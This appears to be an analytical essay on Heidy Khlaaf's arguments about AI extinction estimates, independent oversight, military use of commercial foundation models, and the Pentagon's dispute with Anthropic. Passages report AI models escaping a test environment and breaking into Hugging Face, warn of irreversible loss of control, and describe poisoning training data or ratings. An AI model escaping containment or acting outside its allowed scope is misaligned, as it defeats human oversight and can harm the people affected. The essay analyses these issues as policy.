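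Khlaaf doesn't accept the extinction estimates either. She said on CNN that month that such claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show them to be wrong. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in WIRED in November and pointed to established methods of risk assessment.

The published estimates give her good reason for doubt. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures as low as 10% to 20%, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. The forecasters also aren't predicting the same event, since some mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss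 of control over society.

Taken literally, though, the demand for falsifiability would also rule out Starr's design target. Nobody could check a yearly risk of 10⁻⁸ by watching a million people for a century to see whether one died. Engineers instead test the parts of such an estimate, such as how often a valve sticks. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests something similar for AI. Without any historical frequency, researchers can still study mechanisms, test components and ask experts for their judgement, but a credible forecaster should state the assumptions and say which observations would change the forecast. For example, an experiment can refute the claim that a model will leave its test environment to reach a goal, and the events of July supported that claim. Extinction would require several more steps, and each needs its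 own evidence.

Nuclear thresholds also make the extinction estimates harder to set aside. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's yearly risk. It is about 100 times Starr's proposed upper bound for a nuclear plant. Even if Hubinger had overstated the danger a hundredfold, the risk from AI would still be at that bound and 10,000 times Starr's design target. This comparison doesn't show that Hubinger's estimate is correct. But by the standard that Khlaaf and Myers West recommend, doubting the estimate isn't enough. Someone would have to show that the risk is below about 0.1% a decade, and nobody knows how to do that.

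People who fear extinction have a further reason not to wait for measured failure rates. An engineer can test a heater's cut-off thousands of times and replace it when it fails, but nobody could try again after an irreversible loss of control over AI. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, warned in September of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. If he is right, a regulator who ignored every danger until someone had measured it would do nothing to prevent this one.

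Safety engineers don't follow such a rule, and Khlaaf doesn't propose one. She wants evidence that a system is safe before it is used, so she and Christiano could support the same restriction on an unproven system. They differ over which dangers deserve a regulator's attention. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that speculative dangers serve as a pretext for lower standards and faster adoption. That argument fits poorly with Franzen's report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed the extinction warnings with a call for labs and countries to "pace" AI development and admit more outside observers. Still, some evidence of danger should be required, because otherwise an imagined catastrophe could justify almost anything, including a rush to build dangerous AI before a rival does.

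### Independent oversight

Also in September, Khlaaf called in *Nature* for independent oversight of AI like that of aviation and banking. This is probably the most practical part of her case, because nobody has to settle the odds of extinction first. An outside reviewer can publish doubts about a company's evidence, but a regulator with the powers Khlaaf has in mind could also refuse approval until the company supplied better evidence.

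Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on how much risk AI may impose. The main difficulty is that this can take years or decades, as they accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed seven years after Three Mile Island to settle its safety goals, and AI models change a lot in seven years. But the NRC had other rules in force throughout, and it intended the goals to supplement them. An AI regulator could also start with interim rules, such as requiring developers to isolate models during dangerous tests and to report every escape, while the public debated how much risk to accept.

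## Commercial AI models in military use

Armed forces are adopting AI before the public has decided how much risk to accept from it. In their 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues warned that armies were adapting commercial foundation models to help find and select targets while policymakers focused on other issues. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

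The policy debate had centred on whether commercial AI models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 2024 paper called this danger hypothetical. It argued for more attention to intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the work of tracking a conflict and finding targets, because armies already used AI for it and civilians were dying.

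Fear of CBRN weapons also shaped the proposed remedies. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Other proposals would restrict the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that a small model built for one military task can outperform a large general one while staying far below the threshold. They also considered guarding the weights futile, since an attacker can use a model's answers alone to recover training data or train an imitation.

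"Futile" is too strong, because an attacker with an imitation of the model, or with some of its training data, is usually worse off than one with the whole model. A government can also worry about CBRN weapons and targeting at the same time. The case for regulating ISTAR would hold even if the fear of AI-assisted CBRN weapons proved justified.

### Personal data and untraceable parts

The paper describes two ways commercial models could endanger the countries that use them, one of which involves personal data. Developers train models on information about people scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Advertisers use this information to find customers, but it can also help an army locate people. A government may ban the sale of its citizens' records to a rival but still allow the sale of a model trained on them. Khlaaf and colleagues found this gap in a 2024 US order on bulk personal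 data. Developers can't reliably remove the records from a model afterwards, because attempts to make it "unlearn" a record can expose that record.

One of the paper's examples fits this argument badly. Someone combined camera glasses with a commercial face-recognition service and a language model. The service found web pages about a stranger, and the model identified the stranger's name and job from those pages. Removing personal data from the model's training set would not have prevented the identification, because the information came from the pages the model was given.

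The other danger is that buyers cannot trace what went into a commercial model, which is trained on much of the web and adjusted using ratings from unknown workers. Armed forces expect records for everything in a critical system, like those that let an aircraft manufacturer trace a cracked bolt to its batch. An adversary could plant misleading material online or corrupt the ratings, and the damage could persist after the army retrains the model on its own data. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Khlaaf later warned of Russian and Chinese propaganda meant to skew the output of language models in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!.

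Khlaaf and colleagues made five recommendations:

- Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk.
- Require traceability for all military AI.
- Find out whether armed forces can build models without commercial components, and whether these would be more accurate and keep secrets better.
- Limit the flow of citizens' personal data, and extend the limits to models trained on it.
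- Restrict the personal data that governments themselves may use for intelligence, so that an agency cannot buy from a broker what it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

They thought it might be necessary to separate military models entirely from commercial ones, but admitted that this would solve only part of the problem. A military-only model would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe its answers might still extract its data. They may concede too much about extraction, since a model confined to a classified network gives an outsider far fewer answers to observe than a public chatbot does. The admission about mistakes matters more, because a commander can know where a model's data came from without knowing how often the model is wrong.

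### Testing for a particular mission

In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West object to judging models for military use by general benchmarks, which score a model on a broad set of tasks such as puzzles. They return to Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft approval, arguing that a good score on puzzles is as little evidence that a model can select targets as a car's safety record is that a helicopter is safe. A relevant test might count how often a model mistranslates Arabic phone calls recorded over a bad line. Armed forces normally test equipment in simulations and war games, then in live exercises, and keep testing it once it is in use.

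The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that it should have started from TEVV, the defence sector's established testing process, instead of assessing general capabilities. The Pentagon replaced the task force with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation", but gave few details of how the cell would conduct tests. Experiments with users can be part of proper validation, but only if the trials resemble the mission and testers count the failures.

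The Intercept reported that Pentagon contracts called on AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. The contracts' stated reason was the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf called this a dubious claim with dangerous implications. The companies know their models best, which justifies asking them for information but not relying on their judgement.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Khlaaf and Myers West grouped it with Task Force Lima as bodies that had turned to capability evaluations. They warned that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would make security failures worse, because threats and hazards interact. But by Khlaaf's own definitions, the new name may be more accurate for a body that studies how people could misuse models for cyberattacks or weapons, so her objection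 is stronger against the institute's choice of work than against its name.

The paper's main examples of undertested AI come from Gaza, where Israeli forces have used foundation models and other kinds of AI. The magazine +972 reported on the first three systems in the table, and the Associated Press reported on the language models.

| System | Reported use | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Recommending buildings to attack | No |
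| Lavender | Marking people as suspected militants | No |
| Where's Daddy | Tracking when suspects were at home | No |
| Language models | Transcribing and translating intercepted communications | Yes |

The civilian deaths that Khlaaf and her co-authors link to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are evidence about AI targeting in general but not direct evidence about commercial foundation models. A bad translation by a commercial model could still feed into those systems. In one case Khlaaf described to Democracy Now!, a language model mistranslated an Arabic word for something like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, but Khlaaf doubts that operators under time pressure usually will, since people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

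Errors also build up when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose that four models in turn transcribe a call, translate it, judge whether the speaker is a fighter and locate the speaker, and that each is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about two-thirds of the time:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The final check can also fail. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data but did not account for dead batteries or children without phones. An army that uses such figures to review its strikes will underestimate the harm and so have less reason to correct the models that chose the targets.

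### The race with China

American officials and AI companies say that the United States must adopt military AI quickly or fall behind China. Khlaaf and Myers West call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. To move quickly, the armed forces accept weaker evidence that a model works. Unreliable models with security holes then enter weapons and command systems, where they fail in combat or an adversary exploits them, leaving the country with the disadvantage it was trying to avoid.

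Each step is plausible, but haste weakens US forces only if the failures do more harm than the added speed does good, and the paper doesn't compare the two. China's forces may also be taking the same shortcuts. The paper does answer the usual analogy with nuclear weapons well. A test explosion showed everyone what a bomb could do, but claims about military AI are hard to check, so a country can race to match capabilities that its rival has only advertised.

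They also fear that low standards will spread from defence to policing, energy and border control. Military and civilian engineers do share standards, but the authors support this with a 2018 presentation on NATO's use of civil standards, which shows standards moving from civilian to military use. Their prediction is reasonable but not yet confirmed.

Delay also has military disadvantages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds, with humans making the final decision on what to shoot. For a defensive system, waiting can lead to more deaths. If a base expects 100 drone attacks in a year, and its present equipment misses 30 of them while a new AI system would miss 10, another year of testing means 20 more hits. But a commander can't say whether the new system would save lives overall without knowing how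 often it shoots at the wrong target, for example by mistaking a friendly helicopter for a drone.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a fast and rigorous way to assure AI systems. They work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. A developer must use evidence to argue that a system will do its job within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Officials approve the argument at set stages, and the developer retests the system when it or its surroundings change. The scheme saves time by telling developers early what evidence they will need.

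Khlaaf has asked for much of this. Like her, Kapusta and colleagues complain that people often ignore the existing safety literature when the system is AI. They also give a good example of why safety and security specialists need to work together. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without realising that an altered image could make it move dangerously, while the security testers look only for familiar software flaws.

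Kapusta and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf about how well the older methods apply to AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that proper military procedures would easily have revealed the risks of the Pentagon's pilot projects. Kapusta and colleagues think that methods designed for predictable software can be insufficient for AI, which is close to what Khlaaf conceded in 2023. Starr would have noticed a gap in their own scheme, which counts a system as "assured" once the "relevant stakeholders" have enough confidence in it. That definition doesn't give the public a say or set a numerical threshold.

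### Three premises that have aged

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in 2024 that almost no model passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That is out of date. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, a size that developers reached in 2024, would need

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 in any case. The more important objection, that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, doesn't depend on how many models pass. A small targeting model would still slip under the line.

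Both papers also say that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. However, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which they could not have learned about in training. Khlaaf could answer that they had seen many similar flaws, but if new problems of a familiar kind count as inside the training data, so does much of what happens in a war. In August, she still held that AI understands nothing beyond its training, and therefore expected it to fail more in warfare than in cyberattacks.

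Khlaaf would do better to rely on a weaker premise, that models solve some new problems and fail at others, and nobody can reliably predict which. Even Kapusta and colleagues, who want faster adoption, call AI algorithms "surprisingly brittle". This unpredictability is enough to justify requiring tests under realistic conditions before the military uses a model to help choose targets.

Of the papers' claims, the description of dangerous capabilities as speculative has held up least well, at least for cyberattacks. Besides the July break-in, the Democracy Now! interview covered a report that AI had carried out an entire cyberattack on a Taiwanese government target, with China the suspected source. Khlaaf accepted that AI can do such things and insisted that the people who build and deploy it are responsible. Neither attack shows that a model could help make a biological weapon, so they don't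 resolve the 2024 paper's doubts about CBRN.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first AI company allowed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, the journalist Karen Hao told Science Friday, and the Pentagon seems to have become quite reliant on them. The contracts barred using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and that Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

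Two courts have since disagreed about the government's actions, under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one designation, finding that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

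Part of the Pentagon's case resembles a concern in the 2024 paper about commercial suppliers. Officials pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights, and feared it might stop the software from working in an operation it disliked. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The court's majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They held that the law covered what Anthropic did to Claude, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

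The remark about amber raises a problem that the ruling did not have to address. In aviation, a significant change to an approved design requires new evidence. A military that wants the newest model every few months must therefore either repeat the relevant tests each time or use a model nobody has tested for the job.

Khlaaf and Myers West would object to both parties' terms. "Any lawful use" grants permission without requiring that a model be reliable enough for a given use. Anthropic's two bans at least ruled out some uses, but a company wrote them, and Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures and the public to settle the question the two sides were bargaining over.

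### Iran, Ukraine and autonomous weapons

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during the dispute. PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), an interview with Khlaaf, noted reports that US forces were using AI in the war as the Pentagon pushed for less human oversight. By August, Khlaaf said, the Pentagon had confirmed that it used Claude for targeting decisions through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir.

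On the first day of the war, a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Khlaaf noted that nobody has publicly established whether AI helped choose the target. She argued that this uncertainty is part of the problem, because investigators can't hold anyone responsible for a recommendation if they can't tell whether it came from a model. Her argument supports the call for traceability that she and her co-authors made in 2024.

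In comments that the AI Now Institute published, Khlaaf called the military's talk of speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". She has been less careful with numbers. In August she put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30% to 60% without tying the range to a particular system or task, though she criticises general benchmarks for the same omission. Even a much more accurate model could flag more civilians than fighters. If 1,000 of 100,000 adults are fighters, and a model flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else, it classifies about 95% of the adults correctly. But it flags 900 fighters and 4,950 civilians, so about 85% of the people it flags are civilians.

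In July the AI Now Institute and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, released *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), a visual guide to AI in targeting. Khlaaf used the launch to criticize the distinction between decision support, where a person approves each target, and autonomous weapons, where nobody does. She considers the distinction superficial in practice if the person approves the machine's choice without scrutiny. According to the AI Now Institute, on 1 December she discussed risk, reliability and accountability in military AI in an episode of BBC News's *AI Decoded* about whether anyone can control autonomous weapons.

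Moffett (2026) recounts in *Faster, not wiser* that on 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine beyond their operators' control. Developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters, and they had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Better accuracy might not have saved the three, since a drone that flew straight to a canister could still have killed people sheltering nearby.
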